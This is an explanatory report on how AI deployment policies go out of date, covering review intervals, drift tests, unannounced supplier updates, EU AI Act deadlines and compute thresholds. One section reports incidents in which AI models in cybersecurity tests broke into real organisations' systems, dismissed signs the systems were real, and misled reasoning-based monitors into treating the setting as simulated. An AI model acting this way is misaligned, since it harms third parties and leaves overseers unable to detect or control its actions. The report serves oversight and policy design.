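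The same model can supply a decay curve for Srivastava and Sah's rule. The January test made management 99.4% confident that the error rate was below 5%. Suppose that an invalidating change makes the test worthless, so that confidence drops back to 5%, its level before the test if all error rates are equally likely. After t years without news, confidence is

e^(−Lt) × 99.4% + (1 − e^(−Lt)) × 5%

With two unnoticed changes a year, this falls below a threshold of 95% after nine days. With 0.4 changes a year, it takes about six weeks. The calculation is too pessimistic, because a test of the old model usually gives some information about its successor. Still, a threshold as high as 95% is realistic only if someone watches for changes or retests often, as the retailer's IT lead does every Monday.

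### The cheapest interval

More frequent reviews keep the policy fresher but cost more. Let c be the cost of one review and h the cost of spending a whole year on a stale policy. If the interval is short, the policy is stale for a share of about LT/2, because a change arrives on average halfway between two reviews. The total yearly cost is then about c/T + hLT/2. It is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + hL/2, equals zero, which gives

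T = √(2c/(hL))

Suppose a review costs the retailer 500 euros in staff time, and a year with a stale policy costs 8,000 euros in wrong refunds and complaints. With two changes a year and no event-based triggers, the cheapest interval is √(1,000/16,000) = 0.25 years, or three months. The table shows the yearly cost of several intervals, using the exact formula for the stale share.

| Interval | Cost of reviews (euros) | Cost of staleness (euros) | Total (euros) |
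|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Half-yearly | 1,000 | 2,900 | 3,900 |
| Quarterly | 2,000 | 1,700 | 3,700 |
| Monthly | 6,000 | 600 | 6,600 |

Half-yearly reviews cost only about 200 euros more than quarterly ones, so the retailer can choose sensibly without precise figures. Monthly reviews are worse than yearly ones, even though they keep the policy up to date 92% of the time.

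With triggers that catch 80% of changes, yearly reviews cost about 2,700 euros in total, including the early re-evaluations. The formula now gives an interval of about seven months, but switching to it would save the shop less than 200 euros a year. Management can therefore reasonably keep its January date, as long as the triggers work.

Reviews and stale approvals both cost much more for a frontier model. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so repeating it monthly would need four people working full time. The harm from a stale approval could cost far more than the review, but no one has a good estimate of it. Without one, a developer can't use the formula to set a renewal date. The formula does show that making reviews cheaper is worthwhile, because if a review costs a quarter as much, the best interval between reviews is half as long.

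Researchers have proposed ways to renew an approval by repeating only the checks that a change affects. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), software labels each part of the safety argument as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change. It also records what new evidence for that part would cost, so that engineers can decide what to renew first. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) applies a formal method to a family of infusion devices that gains a programmable mode. The old evidence still held for existing versions without a visual display, and the method identified which evidence engineers had to recheck for the others. Such methods need a precise description of how the parts of a system depend on each other, which nobody has for the inside of a language model. They would work better for the tools and permissions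 around it.

### Bunched changes and careless reviews

Real changes don't arrive as evenly as those in the model. If the two changes a year always came together, a yearly review would leave the policy stale 37% of the time instead of 57%, because the second change would affect a policy that was already stale. The timing of the review also matters when changes follow a schedule. If the supplier releases a new model every February and the shop holds its review every January, the policy is stale for eleven months each year. Moving the review to March would reduce this to one month without adding a review.

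The assumption that reviews put everything right is more dangerous. Suppose a review notices that a policy is stale only with probability q. The share of time that the policy is fresh is then

q/(1 − (1 − q)e^(−LT)) × (1 − e^(−LT))/(LT)

With two changes a year, quarterly reviews that detect half of the problems leave the policy stale 44% of the time, while thorough reviews every six months leave it stale 37% of the time. A company that doubles the number of reviews without adding staff could therefore have a stale policy more often. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it lengthened its testing interval in 2024, saying it wanted to avoid rushed tests.

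### The cost of false alarms

The retailer's trigger of eight wrong proposals in a batch of 200 goes off by chance in about one batch in twenty, even if the agent is as good as ever. At ten proposals a day, the shop gets through 18 batches a year and can expect about one false alarm. At sixty a day, it gets through 110 batches and can expect five or six, so the same trigger becomes much more disruptive as the shop grows.

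Each false alarm leads to a review and, under the fallback rule, takes refunds away from the agent until the managing director decides. If each decision takes a week, staff needlessly spend five or six weeks a year handling refunds by hand. If the agent really does get worse about once a year, only about one alarm in six is justified. After a few false alarms, a busy director may start renewing the policy without reading the report, and so miss a real decline. Clymer and colleagues similarly warn that very cautious tests of safeguards risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

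The shop could ask for a second batch before it blocks the agent. At sixty proposals a day, two bad batches in a row would happen by chance about once in four years. Waiting for the second batch would delay the block by a few days and make the shop more likely to miss a real decline, since an agent whose error rate has risen to 5% would fail two batches in a row only about 60% of the time. These drawbacks are acceptable while a clerk still checks every refund. But if the agent has paid out money without approval, the IT lead should block it immediately, because waiting for a second case could be expensive.

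### Faster progress

The model also assumes that L stays the same from year to year. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the logarithm of these figures. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

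On this measure, the three months between quarterly reviews now bring as much progress as 21 months did before. A developer would have to hold a review every seven weeks for each one to cover no more progress than a yearly review did in 2025.

The change may be partly temporary. In a LessWrong reply in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that the delayed research then produced results all at once. If so, the steep line may flatten again. Even if it does, a review done just before the jump would have gone out of date quickly.

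Perplexity also leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan objected. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149.

Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only about twofold on a combined index of ability, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. If so, a yearly review now covers about as much progress as two years did before, rather than seven. On either estimate, a fixed interval covers more change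 than it used to.

None of these figures measures L directly, because a more capable model doesn't always undermine the reasons behind a policy. But if L did rise in proportion to progress, the cheapest interval would shrink only by the square root of that increase. If L doubled, a yearly review would become one every eight or nine months, and if it rose sevenfold, one every four or five months. The organisation would then spend more of its time under a stale policy than before, because reviewing often enough to prevent this would cost more than it saved.

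Reviews stop being worthwhile when invalidating changes become too frequent. Without the short-interval approximation, the model has a cheapest interval only if c is less than h/L, which with the retailer's figures means fewer than 16 invalidating changes a year. Above that rate, each review costs more than it saves, because the policy will be stale again within weeks. The shop would do better to reduce the number of changes that matter, for example by paying its supplier to keep one version of the agent's model available, or to lower the refund limit so that a stale policy loses less money. If it can do neither, it should stop letting the agent handle refunds.

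## Which changes in the setting of use can invalidate a policy when the model stays the same?

A retailer that pays its supplier to keep one version of a model available still has to monitor the environment in which the model is deployed. The retailer's four-sentence policy depends on at least eight parts of that environment but directly mentions only one, the staff who approve refunds. Under DO-330, a change in the environment is enough reason to re-examine an approval, but someone has to notice the change first.

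### What the January policy takes for granted

| Part of the setting | Assumption in January | A change that breaks it | A signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | The agent can't move money or goods | It gains the power to send replacement orders | The permission list differs from January's |
| Network access | The agent reaches only the shop's own systems | A new tool opens links that customers send | A test connection to an outside site succeeds |
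| Documents and memory | The agent uses the current returns rules | Someone adds new rules but leaves the old ones in place | The agent gives the old answer to a question about a changed rule |
| Instruction text | The agent follows the text that the shop tested | The marketing team adds "keep answers short" | The live text differs from the approved copy |
| Monitoring | The log contains every refund | A software update stops part of the logging | The payment system shows refunds that the log lacks |
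| Human reviewers | A trained clerk reads each proposal | An untrained temp covers the summer holidays | Reviewers approve planted errors |
| Users | Customers are private buyers | The shop opens to business customers | The mix of requests changes |
| Scale | The agent proposes about ten refunds a day | A sale brings sixty a day | The daily count rises |

Permissions also need to be checked in combination, because together they can create new risks. Suppose the agent is allowed to change delivery addresses in March and to send replacements for lost parcels in April. Neither permission concerns refunds, but together they could let a fraudster talk the agent into sending goods worth 300 euros to a new address. The 100-euro limit doesn't cover this, because in January the agent couldn't send anything.

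A permission list also shows only what the agent is supposed to be able to do. If an update makes the payment system approve refunds under 20 euros automatically, the agent's permissions look the same, but those refunds are now paid without a clerk's approval. The IT lead can check for this by entering a 10-euro refund in a copy of the system and seeing whether it waits for approval.

Other systems may also start to rely on the agent. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, recommends mapping these downstream dependencies before retiring a system, but the map is just as useful while the system is running. If the accounts department began closing the accounts of customers the agent had labelled frequent complainers, a careless label could do much more damage than management had considered in January.

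### Tests that were open to the internet

Anthropic discovered in 2026 that some of its cybersecurity tests did not take place in the setting it had assumed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice network. Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it adds to released models, to measure what the models could do. The company acknowledges that this is safe only if nothing in the test can reach the outside world.

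The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had left a connection open, and models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Neither company knew about the connection until July, when Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records the first search had missed.

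An event-based trigger would probably not have helped, because the setting seems never to have matched its description. Anthropic concludes that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The retailer can check its routes with little effort by trying a test connection that should fail.

The open connection was only part of the problem. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September because further analysis suggested that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic's earlier tests had never mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world, so they hadn't revealed this behaviour. An unexpected setting can therefore undermine both an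 organisation's safeguards and what it thinks it knows about the model.

The cause was different in a separate British test, where the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Checking the connection would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Monitoring can also fail when the monitor has false information about the setting. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor should therefore get its information about the setting from a source other than the agent it monitors.

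A broken monitor is easy to overlook because the list of alarms can be empty either when the agent is behaving well or when the logging has stopped. The IT lead can enter a harmless test event every week and check that it appears in the log. Little settled guidance exists beyond such basic checks. NIST (2026) held three workshops and reviewed the literature on monitoring deployed AI systems, and reports repeated calls for more guidance on methods.

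### Documents, memory and instructions

An agent that looks up documents can start giving different answers when someone edits one of them. *Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) distinguishes the facts a task depends on from the context, the material the model actually receives, and lists four ways the context can be inadequate.

Suppose the retailer cuts its voluntary return period for shoes from 60 days to 30. In an availability failure, the new rule is in a folder that the agent can't open. In a fidelity failure, an automatic summary leaves out the words "shoes only". In a selection failure, the agent's search finds the old page first. In a utilization failure, the model receives the right page and still answers "60 days".

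According to Qiu, the first three mainly concern the software around the model, while the last depends heavily on the model itself. The IT lead can often tell whether the software or the model is at fault by pasting the correct page into the conversation. If the agent then answers correctly, the fault is probably in the software, and the IT lead doesn't need to retest the model on all 300 refund cases. Qiu reports no experiment and warns that the distinction isn't sharp, because the way software presents a document affects how well a model uses it.

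Stored memory is harder to check because it differs between customers. If the agent noted in January that a customer had 60 days to return shoes, it may repeat this in April, even after the shop has replaced every document. The Monday test cases would miss this if they start with an empty memory. The IT lead should run some of those tests from a copy of a long-standing customer's account.

Changes to the instruction text are easy to detect, since a computer can compare the live text with the approved copy every night, but their effects are harder to predict. For example, an instruction to keep answers short is not about consumer law, but the agent might follow it by leaving out the sentence about the withdrawal function at the end of its answer on withdrawals.

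### Drift in requests and drift in right answers

Drift is a gradual or sudden change in the data a system handles. Banks see it in credit scorecards, models that predict whether a borrower will default. A bank that lends to 100 people with an average default risk of 5% expects about five of them to default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives two possible explanations if many more do. The bank may now have a different mix of customers, which is drift in the inputs, or customers with the same attributes may have become riskier, which is drift in the relation between inputs and correct answers, often called concept drift.

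The mix of requests to the retailer's agent drifts between January and June. Delivery questions fall from 50% of requests to 35%, complaints rise from 20% to 35%, and refund requests stay at 30%. Suppose the agent mishandles 1% of delivery questions, 2% of refund requests and 7% of complaints. Its overall error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.4%, although it is no worse at handling any type of request.

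The correct answer to a request can change while the request stays the same. Suppose a shop gives refunds for parcels that are ten days late because they are almost always lost. The shop then switches to a slower carrier, and most parcels that are ten days late now arrive a few days later. Customers write the same messages as before, but an immediate refund is now usually the wrong answer.

Rerunning the 300 old refund cases would not reveal this. The agent would still score 98%, because the answers on file predate the new carrier. Someone who knows about the new carrier has to judge a sample of recent cases.

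### The population stability index

A bank may have to wait a year to find out who defaults, so it also compares its current customers with those it had when it built the model. The usual measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the old share of category i and qᵢ is the new share. A category adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share rose or fell.

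| Request type | January | June | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.054 |
| Refunds | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Complaints | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.14 |

By convention, an index below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and anything higher means a significant change that may require a new model. On this scale, the retailer should investigate.

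The bands have a weak basis. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace the bands to a 1994 work by Lewis and call them arbitrary. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use the bands without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

Those error rates depend on sample size. If the retailer calculated its January and June shares from only 50 requests each, chance alone would push the index above 0.10 about 29% of the time. False alarms are more common with more categories. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten categories, the index indicated that a new model was needed in nearly a quarter of trials in which nothing had changed. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated a month of daily monitoring on data with 14 features and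 no drift. At a threshold of 0.2, the index raised an alarm on all 30 days when there were 50 records a day, but on an average of fewer than two days when there were 200.

*Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) describes a test that accounts for sample size. The retailer multiplies the index by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the numbers of requests in the two samples. For three categories and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags a shift when the result exceeds 5.99. With 50 requests in each sample, the result is 3.4, so the shift could easily be due to chance. With 100 in each, it is 6.9, and chance would produce a shift that large only about 3% of the time.

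A common mistake is to multiply by m alone, which treats the January shares as exact. With samples of equal size, this doubles the result and, for three categories, raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 22%.

In very large samples, the test picks up changes that don't matter. With 10,000 requests in each sample, it would flag a shift of two percentage points from delivery questions to complaints. Potgieter and colleagues therefore prefer to check whether any category's share has changed by more than a limit the organisation sets in advance.

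The retailer can use the reasons for its policy to work out how large a shift it can tolerate. Suppose management would accept an overall error rate of 5%. If refund requests stay at 30% and the error rates for each type of request don't change, complaints would have to reach about 62% of requests before the agent exceeded that limit. A complaint share of 35% is a real shift, but it gives management no reason to withdraw the agent.

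No version of the index would detect the agent's new power to issue refunds, because the formula uses only the share of each request type. If the shares stayed at 50%, 30% and 20% while the agent gained access to the shop's entire bank account, the index would be exactly zero. It could also stay at zero after the change of carrier. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that these measures miss anything outside the model, such as the effect of the salesperson who makes the call.

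The index can also rise when customers haven't changed. If a manager starts counting late parcels as complaints instead of delivery questions, the shares will shift immediately.

### Sepsis alerts in 24 hospitals

The COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals use, alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected its scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the data by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

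The model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. The number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation because nurses reported that there were too many.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, so the study doesn't show that it had fallen. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them set off alerts. But even a correct alert may have been less useful than before, because many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is viral. The policy of acting on alerts could therefore have become unsound even if the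 model was as accurate as before.

Monitoring the alert data could have revealed the problem before the nurses warned of it. In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with alerts stayed at 9% or 10%. It rose to 11% in the second week of the outbreak and 15% in the third, so a trigger set at 12% would have gone off in the third week. The total number of alerts was slower to rise. It fell slightly in the second week because there were fewer patients. An organisation should therefore monitor the share of patients with alerts as well as the total number of alerts.

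The same software can also perform differently in different places. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It found large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and it advises hospitals to check the model on their own patients. A hospital that copied another's approval would be relying on evidence about the other hospital's patients.

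The number of alerts also matters because it determines how much work staff have. One of the sepsis study's authors said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

The retailer's clerk has a similar limit. At ten proposals a day and an error rate of 2%, the agent makes 73 wrong proposals a year. If the clerk catches 90% of them, about seven get through. At sixty proposals a day, the agent makes 438 wrong ones a year, and if the clerk is rushed and catches only 70%, about 131 get through. A sixfold increase in proposals has then produced an eighteenfold increase in wrong refunds.

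### Updates that the supplier doesn't announce

A supplier can change an agent's behaviour without changing the model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three causes, all in the product around the model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, had not changed.

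The first cause was a change on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. The second was a bug in a change made on 26 March. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but the bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the agent "seem forgetful and repetitive", according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. The third was an instruction to be less wordy, added on 16 April, which combined with other changes to the instructions to make the agent write worse code.

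The changes reached different users at different times, so the symptoms looked inconsistent. Anthropic says it had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. A customer with less access would find the problems even harder to identify.

Whether such an update changes the model or the environment depends on what the customer buys. A shop that uses a supplier's finished agent receives the model, its settings, its memory and part of its instructions as one product, and can't see which of them has changed. A shop that builds its own agent and connects to the model through the supplier's programming interface controls more of these parts. The three changes to Claude Code did not affect the programming interface.

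The retailer's clause covers only a new model and requested changes to the agent, so it doesn't apply when the supplier rewrites its own part of the instructions without asking. Management should extend the clause to any change by the supplier that can affect the agent's answers. Until then, the Monday test cases offer some protection.

Version pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model instead of whichever version the supplier currently offers under a general name. It lets the shop decide when to switch and compare the old and new versions on the same cases first. But pinning would not have prevented any of the problems with Claude Code, because the model never changed. It also works only until the supplier withdraws the old version, and it does nothing about new customers or a new carrier.

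Change notices can cover what pinning leaves out. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, examine what happens when users can't tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same question. The explanation may not exist, may be inaccessible to the user, or may be too technical to help. They argue that leaving users uninformed about changes undermines their reasons for relying on the system, while notifying them of every small change would overwhelm them. They propose that suppliers disclose only changes above a threshold of importance and tell different people about different changes. They illustrate the idea with a medical example but haven't tested it on users.

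The retailer could ask its supplier to tell the IT lead about any change to the model, its default settings, its memory or the supplier's own instructions, including the date and expected effect. But the supplier would still decide which changes are important enough to mention. Before Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder. A supplier that saw similar results might reasonably decide the change was too small to report, so the retailer still needs its own tests.

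## How does a change in the law make a policy out of date?

Governments publish their laws, so a legal change is easier to notice than a change a supplier makes to its product without telling anyone. The retailer's legal adviser will find it harder to work out which of the many announcements affect the policy, and how soon.

### Why "new regulation" is too vague a trigger

Suppose a company's policy requires a re-evaluation "when there is new AI regulation". Staff could reasonably start it on any of nine dates in the case of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the European Union's AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the main steps. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the change in November 2025. Negotiators agreed on a text in May 2026, the Parliament adopted it on 16 June and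 the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Some provisions apply from 2 December 2026, others only from December 2027 or August 2028.

A better trigger names the kind of event that should prompt a re-evaluation. The urgency of the re-evaluation depends on whether the change in the law already applies and whether it affects one of the policy's written reasons.

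| Legal event | Example | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of a new duty | The EU publishes a ban that will apply in four months | Scheduled, to finish before the ban applies |
| Start of a duty | The ban applies | Immediate, unless staff have already finished it |
| Guidance or technical standard | A regulator explains how to label chatbots | Scheduled, or immediate if it contradicts the policy |
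| Changed definition or threshold | A law narrows what counts as a high-risk system | Immediate if the change already applies |
| Postponement | A duty will start 16 months later | Immediate check of which dates moved, then scheduled |
| Repeal | A president revokes an order | Immediate for rules that exist only because of the order |
| Court ruling | A court interprets an existing duty more strictly | Immediate |

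Court rulings are easy to overlook because the text of the law stays the same. Suppose a shop's policy relies on a clerk to approve each refund before money moves, and a court decides that a shop must pay any refund its chatbot promises. The chatbot could now commit the shop to a refund by mistake before the clerk sees anything. The shop should start re-evaluating its policy on the day of the ruling, because courts usually treat a ruling as explaining what the law already required.

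Guidance on a law often arrives late. The Commission published its guidelines on the Act's transparency duties on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before those duties applied. A company that had finished its policy in June had only those thirteen days to check it against the guidelines.

A changed definition can move a system from one legal category to another. Under the Act, an AI system may count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The Omnibus makes clear that a system meant only for purposes such as convenience or better performance is not a safety component. A lift manufacturer that had cautiously classified its software for shortening waiting times as a safety component can now reconsider that classification.

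The Omnibus also softened a duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations that use AI must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level. This change alone does not justify shortening the training of the retailer's clerks, because the retailer trains them mainly to catch wrong refunds, which they still have to do. A policy should therefore record its legal and practical reasons separately.

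### The AI Act's changed timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First bans and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Transparency for chatbots and generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
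| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties are therefore law but do not yet apply. The EU postponed them because the authorities and technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

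The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can evaluate their models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

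The start of enforcement changed none of these duties, so a provider that already complied had nothing to re-evaluate. If a provider's policy tolerated gaps because nobody could punish it for them, that reason no longer applied once enforcement began. The retailer isn't a provider, but it could lose its agent at short notice if the Commission restricted the supplier's model, which is another reason to keep staff who can handle refunds by hand.

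### Policies that are too strict or too lax

Suppose a recruitment agency decided in 2025 that from 2 August 2026 its staff would use only CV-screening software that had passed the EU AI Act's assessment for high-risk systems. On that date, suppliers had no duty to carry out the assessment and hardly any standards to base it on. The agency would have had to stop using the software or break its own policy. It may still want an early check for discrimination, but it would have to define one itself.

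A policy based on the original timetable can also be too lax. Suppose a company offers an image-editing app, and its policy lists only the practices that the Act banned in February 2025. The ban that started on 2 December 2026 covers systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It can also cover an ordinary image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company following the original timetable would have had no scheduled date to check whether this ban applied to its app.

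The retailer could also have missed a duty that wasn't delayed. Clancy (2026) reported in June, in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, that organisations would still have to tell customers from August about their use of chatbots. An adviser who read only that the EU had delayed the AI Act might have crossed out the 2 August date. The retailer's clause wouldn't have prevented this, because it covers only new duties on refunds and withdrawals. It should cover any duty that affects how the agent deals with customers.

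Relying on a proposal is risky too. The postponement was only a plan until 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a law firm's notice from that day, describes the publication as coming at the last minute. A company that stopped preparing in November 2025 was relying on the Parliament and the national governments to agree in time. It would have been safer to continue with work that was useful either way, such as listing its AI systems, and to hold back only the spending that depended on the August deadline.

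The new dates could also move. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gained time. The Omnibus urges the Commission to have guidance and standards ready in time to avoid further delays. The recruitment agency should plan for December 2027, the date set in law, but it could check in mid-2027 whether the standards exist. If they don't, it will need another way to judge the software and should watch for a second postponement.

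### How the Act provides for its own ageing

The Act sets several dates on which officials must consider changing it, so organisations can put these in their calendars years ahead. *Recital 174*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives rapid technological development as one reason for these reviews.

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's text, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, the Commission must report on whether to extend the high-risk categories and the transparency duties. It must also review the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that, and report on enforcement by 2 August 2031.

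The first yearly assessment came out on 22 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. It recommended no immediate change to the high-risk list and called it too early to judge how the bans were working. But it identified a possible gap in the rules on AI-generated sexual abuse material and intimate images, which the Omnibus closed two months later. Negotiators had also agreed on that change in May, so the assessment may not have caused it. Still, anyone who read the assessment learned which rule was likely to change next. The shop's legal adviser could reasonably treat each assessment as a reason to check the policy, but not to suspend the agent.

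The AI Act also puts a time limit on most of the Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts, which change certain details of a law without the full legislative procedure. These powers last for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before they expire. This is close to the opposite of a sunset clause, because the powers continue if nobody acts. Either institution can also revoke them at any time, although any delegated acts already in force stay valid.

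When the Commission adopts a delegated act, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The act can take effect sooner only if both confirm that they won't object. Companies therefore usually get at least three months' warning, the same as the notice period in the retailer's clause. They can get less warning of other changes. The Omnibus, for example, was published nine days before the old August deadline. The clause should therefore take effect three months before a new duty applies or on the day the law is published, whichever is later.

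### The presumption at 10²⁵ operations

The Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including assessing and reducing that risk and reporting serious incidents. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which *Recital 111* defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is difficult to measure directly, *Article 51* presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) in total.

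The presumption can be wrong in both directions, so the Act includes two corrections. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the extra duties remain. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, under Article 52 (text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). Recital 111 lists some of the criteria, such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

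Training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it was when lawmakers chose the threshold, partly because developers find better algorithms. If these make training three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²³ in 2026, because 3³ = 27. A new model could then be as capable as one that was above the threshold in 2023 with a twenty-seventh of the compute.

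Meanwhile, training compute grew by an average factor of four to five a year between 2010 and 2024, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025). At fourfold growth, the largest training run would go from 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ in 2026, and models far behind the leaders would also pass the threshold.

These two trends call for opposite corrections. If the threshold should identify models as capable as the leading models of 2023, it should fall to 3.7 × 10²³. If it should identify the leading models of the day, it should rise to 6.4 × 10²⁶, more than 1,700 times as high. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) interprets the Act in the second way and concludes that the threshold has to move with the frontier. The definition in Recital 111 supports this reading, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. But a model doesn't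 become less dangerous because a competitor has built a better one. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so, unless society has built better defences.

Another reason is that models now use more computation for inference, the process of answering. A model that makes many attempts at a hard problem is much more likely to solve it than one that makes a single attempt, even if both took the same computation to train. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. None of the laws it compares bases a duty on inference computation. The AI Act counts computation used to generate synthetic training data, but not computation the finished model uses to answer customers.

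A developer can also deliberately stay below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or training a smaller model and using more compute for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that regulators have no independent technical way to verify the figures that developers report.

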